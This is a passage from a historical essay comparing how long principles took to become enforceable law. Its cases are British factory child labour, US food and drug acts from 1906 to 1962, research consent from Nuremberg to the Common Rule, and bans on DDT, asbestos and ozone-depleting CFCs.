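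Nardinelli attributes part of the decline in child labour to the move from water to steam. Nardinelli's cautious estimate is that children made up 21% of the workforce in water-powered mills in 1835, compared with 14% in steam mills. In Manchester, a steam town, the share was 11%. The average would therefore have fallen as steam replaced water, even without a law. But this can't account for the whole drop between 1835 and 1838. Even if every mill had become like Manchester's within those three years, the share would have fallen only to 11%, whereas in the returns it fell to 7.9%. The steepest fall also came just as enforcement began, which suggests that the law had an effect. William Cooke Taylor, an opponent of the Acts, complained in 1844 that the number of children aged nine to thirteen in Manchester's factories had fallen from 21,977 in May 1835 to 10,627 in February 1839. *Senior vs.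 Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act* (Özgür, 2012) quotes these figures.

Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, also finds that children's share of the cotton workforce fell significantly before the 1830s. The first mills relied on children because adults who had never worked in a factory were not very productive there. A generation later, many adults had grown up working in the mills, and owners could hire them instead.

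*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) questions whether child labour fell after 1833. The study traced children from the age certificates and school registers of two large cotton firms, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt Mills in Derbyshire, in the 1851 census. The census had missed the factory work of about a third of them. Correcting the figures for cotton alone gives an estimate of 58,000 children under 13 working in textiles in 1851. The estimate rises to 72,000 if the census was equally wrong about wool, silk and linen. Both exceed the inspectors' figure of 56,000 for 1835. At the Strutt Mills, children made up 17.9% of the workforce in 1838, 22.0% in 1841 and 11.5% in 1844, and their number did not fall markedly until after 1860.

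This weakens the inspectors' figures but doesn't settle the question. Before there was an effective law, owners had little reason to hide children, and Nardinelli suggests that a low count would have invited legislation. Once inspectors could fine them, owners had a reason to pass off a twelve-year-old as thirteen, so part of the recorded drop after 1835 may not have happened. On the other hand, the Strutt records begin in 1838 and can't show whether the firm had dismissed children in the three years before. You and Tertzakian acknowledge that they cannot directly test whether there was a decline before 1833, although they think such a decline unlikely. Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, objects to Nardinelli on different grounds, questioning whether a model of free individual choice fits decisions to send small children into such workplaces.

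Much of this argument concerns the number of children employed, but the 1833 Act limited hours and required schooling for those aged nine to twelve, so a mill could employ as many of them as before and still obey. Quarry Bank's records suggest that large firms did eventually adapt. In the spring of 1851 it had 36 "half-timers" among its 406 workers. Under an Act of 1844, these children could work six and a half hours a day if they also went to school for three. The mill paid them 1s 3d a week, half the starting wage for full-time work. The school registers that You and Tertzakian used are also evidence of the law's effect. The case that the Acts changed conduct is fairly good for hours and schooling, at least in big mills after 1844, but weak for the number of children employed.

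In the United States, child labour began to decline before the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 restricted it. Women and children made up over 40% of the manufacturing workforce in the Northeast in 1832, and *Women, Children, and Industrialization in the Early Republic* dates the start of a long fall in their share to about 1840. The economic historian Whaples adds that textile mills relied on children until the early twentieth century. The census counted about 18% of children aged 10 to 15 as working in 1900 and under 5% in 1930. State laws and compulsory schooling may explain some of this decline.

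### Who gained from the 1833 Act

Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, concluded that Parliament passed an effective law in 1833, after three decades of ineffective ones, because leading textile manufacturers wanted it. Their large mills mostly ran on steam and depended less on children. Many smaller competitors used water power and kept children late to make up for time lost to drought and flood. A limit on children's hours would raise the small mills' costs and cut their output, allowing the large owners to sell at higher prices. The Reform Act of 1832 had just given the textile industry more seats in Parliament.

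Part of Marvel's evidence is that inspectors penalised small mills disproportionately often after the Act, as Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) recounts. Marvel was unsure whether this was because the big owners had political influence or because small mills committed more offences. *The Industrial Revolution* makes the second explanation plausible, since it describes the small water mills as "the worst in every respect". It adds that they were already dying out in competition with steam. If so, the large owners had less to gain from a law against them. Marvel's view fits better with what John Cam Hobhouse told the Commons in 1831, when he was promoting a factory bill. He said that leading manufacturers supported it because they could not compete with small factories that worked through the night.

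The Act, however, let a mill that had lost time through too little or too much water extend its working time by three hours a week until it had caught up. Manufacturers who wrote the law to ruin the water mills would hardly have included that provision. The division between large steam mills and small water mills was also not clean. Quarry Bank's owner ran one of the largest cotton businesses in Britain and had installed a 100-horsepower water wheel there in 1819. Still, You and Tertzakian agree with Marvel that large firms could better afford the schools and shifts that the law made necessary.

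Other writers have credited other groups. The economist Nassau Senior wrote in 1837 that the adult cotton spinners were behind the campaign. He argued that they wanted shorter hours for themselves but knew Parliament would not limit the hours of grown men, so they asked for a limit on children, whose help the men needed to work. Karl Polanyi, writing in 1944, mainly credited landowners, who opposed the mill owners over the price of food. Özgür checked both theories against four books that contemporaries wrote between 1835 and 1845. Andrew Ure and Cooke Taylor blamed the spinners and their unions, while Peter Gaskell and Engels thought that bad working conditions had moved Parliament to act. Ure's account of people's motives is less credible because he also described the children in the mills as "lively elves" whose work resembled a sport.

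## Pharmaceuticals: safe medicines and consent to research

From 1907, American federal officials could seize drugs, but the law did not require a drug to be safe until 1938. Enforcement powers came before the safety rule, whereas Britain had factory laws for decades before it had inspectors able to enforce them.

Two principles in medicine need separate timelines. The first is that a manufacturer must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, a requirement later extended to showing that it works. The second is that nobody should take part in a medical experiment without agreeing to it.

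### The Food and Drugs Act of 1906

Bills to regulate food and drugs had come before Congress since 1879, so the first general federal law took 27 years. President Theodore Roosevelt signed it on 30 June 1906, a few months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the filth in Chicago's meat-packing plants.

Lehnhard (1973), in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, explains that the law banned trade between states in "adulterated" and "misbranded" drugs. Both terms concerned whether a drug matched its description, so a poison was legal if it was accurately labeled. A drug was adulterated if it fell short of the strength or purity its maker claimed. It was misbranded if the label misstated the contents or failed to give the amount of alcohol, narcotics and certain other substances.

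In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the ban on false labels did not cover false claims of a cure. Congress amended the Act the next year, but only to ban claims that were both "false and fraudulent", so officials had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. Cavers reports in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the government spent ten years and $75,000 getting a tuberculosis claim off the label of a product that had started out as a horse liniment. Cavers also reports that the producer of "Banbar", a harmless weed extract sold to diabetics, was acquitted, although a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die.

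### What the bill of 1933 left out

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, set up a small group to draft a replacement, including Cavers, a law professor. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill on 12 June and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

This bill did not require proof of safety before sale, so it is not the natural start of the count. It classed a drug as adulterated if using it as the label directed was or might be dangerous to health. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the Department of Agriculture, could have seized such a drug once it was on the market, and would have had to prove the danger in court. Cavers thought a licensing system would protect consumers far better. But the group's task was to revise the law within the FDA's existing role of detecting violations after the event, and he believed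 Congress would not have accepted anything more ambitious.

Even this milder bill took five years. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing the same product in many places at once, and in 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict the practice. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep its control over advertising, and in June 1936 the House of Representatives voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have given the FDA part of that control. Apple growers sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, a poison, and wanted judges to be able to overrule the department's limits on how much could remain on the fruit.

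Before the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937, the Senate had passed versions of a new law in May 1935 and March 1937, and the House had passed one in June 1936, but the two houses could not agree on a text. Lehnhard's claim that Congress took no action towards a new law until the deaths is therefore too strong.

### Sulfanilamide and the Act of 1938

Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug that doctors had used safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous, and sent out 633 shipments of it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide".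 An experiment on a few animals or a look at the medical journals would have shown that the mixture was poisonous.

Patients began to die that autumn, many of them children with sore throats. Counts of the deaths vary from at least 73 (Cavers) to 105 (Wax, 1995, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*) and 107 (Lehnhard). Almost all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining bottles, and they recovered all but six of the 240 gallons. Their only legal ground for seizing the drug was that "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the drug contained no alcohol. Had the company called it a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it.

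Cavers concedes that the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the earlier bills. The FDA would have had a better reason to seize the drug, but only after patients had swallowed it. In the special session of Congress that autumn, Copeland therefore introduced a separate bill to bar any new drug from interstate trade until the Secretary of Agriculture had found it not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman introduced a fuller version, which was added to the main bill with minor changes. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the main bill into law on 25 June 1938.

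Under the new section, a manufacturer had to send the FDA an application with its safety tests, the drug's composition, its production methods and the proposed label. Officials could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe. If they did not act within 60 days, which they could extend to 180, the drug could go on sale. Drugs already on the market were exempt.

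The requirement to prove safety before sale was thus added after the deaths, so its lag is measured from late 1937. The section became law about seven months later. It took effect on signing, whereas most of the Act took effect a year later, and the FDA already had the staff to apply it. Enforcement began less than a year after the requirement was stated, compared with at least 37 years for British factory children.

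The figure is this short partly because nobody in Congress had proposed the rule for ordinary drugs until people had died. The idea was older. The Biologics Act of 1902, the earliest statute listed in *History of Federal Regulation*, already required makers of vaccines and antitoxins to hold a federal licence. If the count starts there, the rule took 36 years to spread from vaccines to other medicines. If the principle is only that a drug should not be dangerous when used as directed, the count starts with the 1933 bill and is five years.

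### How much the deaths explain

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) uses the 1938 Act to examine a common explanation of new regulation. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event arouses the public, and the outcry drives politicians to act. The event can be a disaster, an exposé or a slow epidemic. In capture theory, the rival explanation, firms obtain regulation that serves their own interests, as Marvel argued of the British Factory Act of 1833.

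The FDA's own history, *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*, says that public outcry over the tragedy reshaped the drug provisions and "propelled the bill itself through Congress". The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) is more cautious about timing but also says that the crisis pushed the bill into law. It gives much credit to women's organisations, which had defended the bill's consumer protections for years.

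The first half of the FDA's claim is sound, since the new-drug section exists only because of the deaths. The second half is less certain. Cavers wrote within months of the Act that there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass. He also doubted that there had been much outcry over the bill. The *New York Times* had apparently put it on the front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate gallery. Cavers attributed the sparse coverage largely to newspapers' fear of losing advertising. He admitted he was biased, and he searched the paper's index only under "Food and Drugs", so he may have missed reports of the poisonings indexed under another heading.

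Two events in 1938 also suggest that Congress was not yielding to public anger. In March it settled the dispute over advertising by giving authority over it to the Federal Trade Commission, which removed an obstacle unrelated to sulfanilamide. Then on 1 June, more than seven months after the deaths became known, the House passed the bill with the apple growers' clause on court review still in it. The Secretary of Agriculture had warned that keeping the old law would be better than accepting that clause, and negotiators from the two houses had to soften it. The deaths certainly changed the law's provisions on new drugs and may have brought its enactment forward by a year or two, but both houses had already passed the bill in some form, so it was probably close to enactment anyway.

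### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

The safety rule was tested in 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. The 1938 Act did not specify which tests a company had to run, but according to an FDA account, officials could delay a drug by demanding more data. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe malformations in newborns. The drug harmed thousands of babies abroad.

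Thalidomide still reached some American patients, because the 1938 Act exempted drugs that qualified experts were only investigating, and the company had given it to doctors for trials. Lehnhard reports that a 1962 FDA survey found 3,879 women of child-bearing age who had received the drug, nine of whom had a malformed child. A later count found 17 such births.

Senator Estes Kefauver had investigated the drug industry since 1959 and introduced a bill in April 1961 that required proof of effectiveness, among other things. A committee had cut much of the bill by the time the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's resistance on 15 July 1962. Congress then restored and extended it and passed it unanimously. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the story.

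The Drug Amendments of 1962 required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked. They also ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if officials missed a deadline. Companies had to report side effects, and the government could suspend a drug at once if it posed an imminent hazard. Before testing a drug on people, a company had to submit the results of earlier tests, including animal studies.

Only some of these provisions addressed what had gone wrong. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. Kefauver had wanted that requirement for other reasons, and it passed because of the scandal. In 1938, by contrast, the disaster led to a new clause addressing the failure that had killed people.

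The FDA considered the effectiveness of some drugs before the 1962 rule required it, and took years afterward to apply the rule to older drugs. Its commissioner told Congress in 1964 that since 1938 the agency had weighed the benefits of drugs for life-threatening diseases, because it could not otherwise call a dangerous drug safe enough. For other drugs, the government had to disprove a maker's claims. After 1962 the maker had to prove them, and the FDA could apply this test to drugs it had cleared since 1938. The FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments* puts the number of applications by 1962 at 13,000, so the review was a large task. It was still going on when Lehnhard wrote in October 1973.

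| Duty | First bill | Enactment | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels | 1879 | 1906 | 27 years |
| No drug that is dangerous when used as directed | 1933 | 1938 | 5 years |
| Proof of safety before sale | 1937 | 1938 | 7 months |
| Proof of effectiveness before sale | 1961 | 1962 | 18 months |

These counts start from bills, so they measure how long Congress took and leave out any earlier period when a principle existed only as advice. That period may have been long for the principle that drugs should be effective. In 1905 the American Medical Association set up a council that examined drugs and refused to endorse those whose makers exaggerated what they could do. The council's rules only loosely match the 1962 law, because they did not require proof before sale, but they came from a respected body and had no legal force. Counting from 1905, the lag to the 1962 law is 57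 years.

### Consent: the guidelines of 1931 and the Nuremberg Code

Germany had written rules on consent to medical research before the Nazi experiments. In 1930 a contaminated tuberculosis vaccine killed more than 70 infants in Lübeck, and on 28 February 1931 the German interior ministry issued guidelines on new treatments and human experiments. The guidelines banned experiments on anyone who had not consented and allowed doctors to try a new treatment without consent only in an emergency, but they set no penalties. Although the government had apparently never repealed the guidelines, German doctors during the Second World War froze concentration camp prisoners, infected them with diseases and put them in low-pressure chambers.

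In 1946 and 1947 an American military tribunal in Nuremberg tried 23 people, most of them doctors, for these and other crimes, and convicted 16. Its judgment of August 1947 listed ten conditions that an experiment on human beings must meet, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first condition begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The subject must understand the purpose and the risks, and must be free to refuse or to stop the experiment.

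The tribunal had power over the defendants, seven of whom were executed, but the Code did not bind anyone else. No legislature adopted it at the time, and many American researchers seem to have thought of it as a rule for Nazis that had little to do with their own work. It is still the best point from which to start counting the years in the United States, because American judges wrote it and it stated the principle without qualification. The American Medical Association had adopted a shorter set of rules in December 1946 that also required voluntary consent, but starting from those rules adds less than a year.

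In June 1964 the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, which was not legally binding. It was easier for practising researchers to accept than the Nuremberg Code. A guardian could consent for someone who was legally unable to, and when an experiment was part of a patient's treatment, the doctor had to seek consent only where possible.

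### From Beecher's paper to the National Research Act

The first American statute to mention consent to research was the drug law of 1962. Companies testing a new drug had to make their researchers promise to get informed consent from the people who received it. The "certain exceptions" that Lehnhard notes were broad, because a doctor could go without consent by judging that getting it was not feasible or was against the patient's interests. The law also covered only drugs, so it did not apply to research on surgery or psychology.

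Early in 1964, the public learned that researchers had injected live cancer cells into elderly patients at a Brooklyn hospital without their consent. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that activists used to argue for regulation, says hearings and lawsuits followed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, avoided responsibility. But more hospitals set up committees to review research in advance, like the one at the NIH's own hospital.

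Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June 1966. It described 22 studies in which researchers had endangered their subjects. Beecher had drawn them from a collection of 50, only two of which mentioned consent. The work came from respected institutions, and much of it had appeared in good journals. The 22 included the Brooklyn cancer study and an experiment at Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, where researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis. Beecher did not ask for a law, because he thought a conscientious researcher protected patients better than any rule.

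In 1932 the US Public Health Service began the Tuskegee study, in which it observed several hundred poor Black men with syphilis in Alabama without telling them what they had. It withheld treatment even after penicillin became the standard cure, because the researchers wanted to see at autopsy what the untreated disease had done. The study was known within medicine, since the researchers published results from 1936 on. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Service, began to complain in 1966, but a panel of experts let the study continue in 1969. He eventually went to the press, and the Associated Press published the story on 25 July 1972.

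Congress passed the National Research Act two years later, and President Nixon signed it on 12 July 1974. It required research institutions that applied for federal health grants to have a review board for experiments on people. The health department had issued regulations containing the detailed rules on consent that May. The Act also created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1978 set out the ethical principles behind such rules.

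This statute came 27 years after the Nuremberg Code and 2 years after the newspaper story about Tuskegee, but Tuskegee was at least the third scandal of its kind in a decade. AI Impacts attributes the Act to Willowbrook as well as Tuskegee, and says the public learned of Willowbrook in 1971, five years after Beecher had described it to doctors. Tuskegee may have had more effect because the government had run the study, and because Congress had spent much of the previous decade on civil rights.

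The 27 years also depend on taking a broad statute as the end point.

| End of the count | Years from 1947 |
|---|---|
| 1962, consent in drug trials, with exceptions | 15 |
| 1966, review as a condition of Public Health Service grants | 19 |
| 1974, National Research Act | 27 |
| 1991, Common Rule | 44 |

The policy in the second row was set without a legislature. In February 1966, months before Beecher's paper came out, the Public Health Service told institutions that it would pay for research on people only if a committee had first reviewed the subjects' rights and the method of obtaining consent. The Service could therefore enforce the principle against many researchers eight years before the statute. But the policy did not restrain the Service itself, which continued the Tuskegee study for another six years. 1974 is the better date for a rule that also binds the government's own researchers.

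### Enforcement through research funding

The government can make research rules binding by attaching them to grants. A university that wants the money signs a promise to follow the rules, and must set up a board at its own expense to read each research plan and consent form before the work starts. If the university breaks its promise, the government can stop paying. Grant conditions avoid two problems with a federal law governing how every doctor experiments. Such a law would have needed inspectors, and it might have met the objection that the states license doctors. The NIH also made its 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA a condition of its grants.

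This arrangement needs few officials because it penalizes the whole institution, which gives managers a reason to control their staff. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, federal regulators suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people. The suspension lasted only days for many projects, but few fines would have worried a university as much. The four factory inspectors of 1833 had no comparable power over the owner of a cotton mill.

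Government departments other than health were slower to adopt the rules. In June 1991, 44 years after the Nuremberg Code, fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted a single set of rules called the Common Rule. It requires a board to review the research and participants to give informed consent, apart from listed exceptions.

Rules enforced through grants don't bind people who take no grants. Senator Edward Kennedy had wanted a permanent national board with authority over human experiments, but in 1974 he settled for the temporary commission, which could only advise. A private clinic or company with no federal money therefore remained outside the Act. It had to follow the FDA's separate rules on consent when it tested drugs, and later medical devices, but it could run other experiments without review.

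For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what about 689,000 users saw in their news feeds, without first asking them, to find out whether other people's moods would affect their own. After the study appeared in 2014, the journal that published it acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

Maryland closed this gap within its borders in 2002 by requiring all research on people to meet the federal standard, whoever pays for it. Few other states have a law that broad. If the principle is that nobody at all should be experimented on without consent, it took 55 years to become binding in Maryland and is still not fully binding in the United States as a whole.

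## Environmental protection: pesticides, asbestos, ozone and climate

People who work in a dusty mill or live under a thinning ozone layer cannot refuse the exposure the way a patient can refuse to join an experiment. They depend on rules about the substance itself, and how long those rules take varies widely. The United States banned most spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) about four years after two chemists warned about these gases, while Britain took a century to ban asbestos. No international body can yet punish a country for missing its climate target.

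### DDT: an old law in the hands of a new agency

Chemists first made DDT in the 1870s, but nobody noticed that it killed insects until 1939. American farmers took it up after 1945 because it was cheap and lasted a long time. That persistence also lets DDT build up in the food chain, where it harms fish and birds. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* brought these harms to wide public attention in 1962.

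EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) lists four government committees that examined DDT between 1963 and 1969, all of which recommended phasing it out. The count here starts with the first committee's report, by the president's science advisers in May 1963, because Carson did not write for an official body.

The federal government already had the power to restrict DDT. A company needed a federal registration to sell a pesticide across state lines, and the Department of Agriculture could cancel that registration. Between 1967 and 1969 the department cancelled several uses of DDT, including against house flies and on cabbage and lettuce, and in August 1970 it added 50 food crops. But more than 80% of the DDT used in the early 1970s went on cotton, and the department, which also had the job of helping farmers grow cotton, had not cancelled that use.

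The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over responsibility for pesticides on 2 December 1970. A month later, it gave notice that it would cancel every remaining registration for DDT, as required by a court order that the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, had won. Sales continued because companies could keep selling a product while they contested its cancellation. A suspension would have stopped sales at once, but the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, twice declined to order one because he found no evidence of an imminent hazard.

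Thirty-one companies asked for a hearing, which ran from August 1971 to March 1972, with 125 expert witnesses and a transcript of 9,312 pages. The hearing examiner recommended withdrawing all the DDT cancellations. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), EPA Administrator Ruckelshaus then reviewed the case personally and overruled the examiner. His order of 14 June 1972 ended almost all remaining uses from the end of that year, nearly ten years after the science advisers' report. A federal appeals court upheld the order in December 1973.

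Congress did not have to pass a new law to cancel DDT. The main change between 1969 and 1972 was in who held the power to cancel, so the EPA deserves much, though not all, of the credit. The Environmental Defense Fund's lawsuit forced the first step, and DDT was already in decline. American use fell from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to under 12 million in the early 1970s, partly because insects had become resistant and better insecticides had come on the market. The Department of Agriculture might also have obeyed a court order to start cancelling, but a Secretary of Agriculture seems less likely to have overruled an examiner who had found in favour of DDT on cotton.

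Ruckelshaus banned DDT partly because substitutes existed, and he delayed the ban by six months so that farmers could switch to them. Some substitutes were highly toxic to the people who handled them, so the EPA and the Department of Agriculture set up a training programme. Where no substitute worked, the EPA made exceptions. In 1974, for example, it allowed DDT against a moth that was attacking forests in the Northwest. In 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to spray 2.25 million pounds of DDT on cotton.

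The order also left out exports and public health. Bouwman, Bornman and colleagues report in *DDT* that many countries banned DDT on farms from the 1970s, but the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants that came into force in 2004, still lets countries use it against malaria. South Africa stopped using it in 1996 but resumed after mosquitoes resistant to the replacement insecticides caused serious outbreaks. The lag a forecaster measures therefore depends on how the principle is worded. "No DDT on American crops" took about ten years to become a binding rule, while "no DDT anywhere" still isn't one after more than sixty years, and malaria control is a fairly good reason for that.

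### Asbestos: a century of warnings

The European Environment Agency (EEA), which supplies the EU with environmental information, published two collections of case studies called *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. The first consists of cases in which authorities had a warning and acted too late or not at all. Gee and Greenberg's chapter, *Asbestos*, begins with Lucy Deane, one of the first women factory inspectors in Britain, who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and seen the "sharp glass-like jagged nature of the particles".

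Policymakers ignored this part of the inspectors' reports. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said that ten people had been working in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive, but nobody checked his story. Murray added that factories were now said to take more trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely to occur, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. The Factory Department pressed for ventilation after experiments on rats in 1911, but its own inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to go further. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

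There was no proper survey until 1930. Merewether, a medical inspector, and Price, a factory inspector, examined 363 asbestos workers and found that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Among those who had worked for twenty years or more, 66% had it. These figures were probably too low, because the sample did not include workers who had left because of illness.

British regulators responded in 1931 with the world's first asbestos dust rules. Bartrip's *Too Little, Too Late* describes broad agreement among historians that the rules arrived long after people understood the hazard. The rules were also weak, covering only parts of the manufacturing process, although workers who installed insulation could breathe in more dust than those who made it. Inspectors brought two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The evidence suggests that this reflected poor enforcement rather than widespread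 compliance, since an official complaint about one Yorkshire plant led to a report that sharply criticised the inspectors for failing to enforce the rules.

The case for a ban rests on later evidence. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a Rochdale asbestos factory had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and quickly fatal cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the patients had been near asbestos, some of them only as children playing on waste dumps. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause. Britain banned all forms of it in 1999, and the EU adopted a ban that member states had to apply by 2005.

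The hundred years from Deane's warning to the bans therefore cover two principles, as the count for the climbing boys did. Deane warned that the dust was dangerous but did not ask for a ban. The principle that factories should control the dust became law 33 years after that warning, but inspectors hardly enforced it before new rules came in 1969, 71 years after the warning. The count for the second principle, that nobody should use asbestos at all, cannot reasonably start before the cancer evidence. Counted from 1964, the British ban took 35 years.

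The diseases themselves caused part of the delay. Lung cancer appears some 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes asbestos dust, and mesothelioma after about 40, so researchers were always measuring the effects of conditions decades earlier. Owners could reply that factories had become cleaner since, and nobody could prove them wrong for another twenty years. By then factories had become cleaner again, and owners could repeat the argument. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray made a version of the owners' argument in 1906, and researchers used another in 1964 to suggest that the Rochdale hazard might be gone.

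Substitutes did less to reduce the use of asbestos than the use of DDT. Some American oil refineries insulated with mineral wool in the 1940s, and by the 1970s most uses of asbestos had a replacement. But asbestos was very cheap, because buyers did not pay for the illness it caused, and the industry's cartels worked to keep substitutes from spreading.

The delay in banning asbestos did a lot of harm. A Dutch study cited by Gee and Greenberg estimated that the Netherlands would have 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030, and building and compensation costs of 67 billion guilders. It estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of these people and saved 41 billion guilders. These estimates depend on how quickly builders would have switched to other materials, but the savings would have been small only if the ban had failed to prevent much of the use.

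### Ozone: a rule before the damage was visible

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, could destroy this ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Molina and Rowland predicted this from chemistry, before anyone had observed a hole in the ozone layer.

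Spray cans were the first use of CFCs that US regulators restricted. In the mid-1970s they accounted for over half of American CFC use, and substitutes were easy to find. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and two other agencies proposed a phase-out, most kinds of aerosol other than toiletries, cleaners and a few similar products already used different propellants. The agencies issued the ban in March 1978. According to *Chlorofluorocarbon phaseout begins*, a report in *Chemical & Engineering News*, its main steps were to end manufacture of the affected sprays after 15 December 1978 and shipment between states after 15 April 1979. Many companies acted before the ban began. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) estimates that CFC releases from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop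 of about two-fifths.

The United States thus had a binding rule a little over four years after the warning, but it covered only the uses that were easy to ban. Refrigeration and other industrial uses remained legal. In Europe, governments settled in 1979 for a voluntary agreement to limit production, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*.

#### Did the ozone hole produce the Vienna Convention?

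Delegates adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985, eight weeks before the British Antarctic Survey's paper on the ozone hole over Antarctica appeared in *Nature* on 16 May. The convention therefore wasn't a response to the discovery of the hole, although it is commonly described as one. AI Impacts, for example, lists the convention as one result of the discovery.

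The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had set up a working group on the convention in 1981, and by the 1985 conference the delegates had a fifth revised draft, according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985). UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, called his opening speech *Facing a Distant Threat*, which suggests he wasn't thinking of a hole that had already opened. A few delegates may have heard rumours of the Antarctic measurements, but those rumours can't explain a text that others had been drafting for four years. A list of events by year can make the convention look like a response to the measurements. The Leicester chronology, for example, puts both under 1985, with the measurements first.

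The Vienna Convention did little by itself. Its members promised to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate measures" to protect health and the environment. *Vienna Convention*, from Turkey's Directorate of Climate Change, describes it as a framework agreement without legally binding controls or targets. UNEP says most of the twenty countries that signed it were in no hurry to ratify. Its content was close to a written principle, even though it was formally a treaty, so its date is a good statement date for the international case.

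The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 introduced binding limits. According to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993), the United States and 22 other countries agreed to halve production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. The EPA issued the rules for American companies in August 1988. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, less than four years after the Vienna Convention and about fifteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

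The ozone hole is more likely to have influenced the Montreal Protocol, because it alarmed the public during the negotiations. But scientists had not settled its cause when the delegates signed, and the research flights that tied it to CFCs were still under way that month. The governments that agreed in 1987 to halve CFC production were therefore acting mainly on a prediction of ozone loss.

#### Producers, substitutes and trade

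Only a handful of companies made CFCs. Five were in the United States, and one of these, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Negotiators could therefore limit CFCs at a small number of chemical plants, without checking millions of refrigerators. With so few producers, DuPont's change of position also mattered. The company had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, but in 1986 it publicly supported an international limit.

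DuPont stood to earn more from patented replacements than from CFCs, which many firms could make. This resembles Marvel's explanation of the Factory Act of 1833, in which large mill owners wanted a rule that would hurt their rivals more than themselves. The timing fits this explanation less well, because good substitutes for refrigeration were not yet on sale in 1987. DuPont had said they could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Substitutes had made the rule on spray cans easy, but companies developed the ones for refrigerators largely because they expected a rule.

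The remaining worry was that CFC production would move to countries that stayed outside the protocol, so the protocol restricted trade with them. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of its entry into force, and later had to restrict imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A 1990 amendment also banned sales of CFCs to non-members. A country that refused to join would have lost both customers and suppliers. Developing countries that used little of the gases got an extra ten years to comply, which gave them a reason to join and also lengthened the lag there by ten years.

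### Climate: reports are binding, targets mostly are not

On climate change, governments copied the ozone approach of agreeing on a general treaty first and limits afterwards. They adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992 to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. It entered into force in March 1994.

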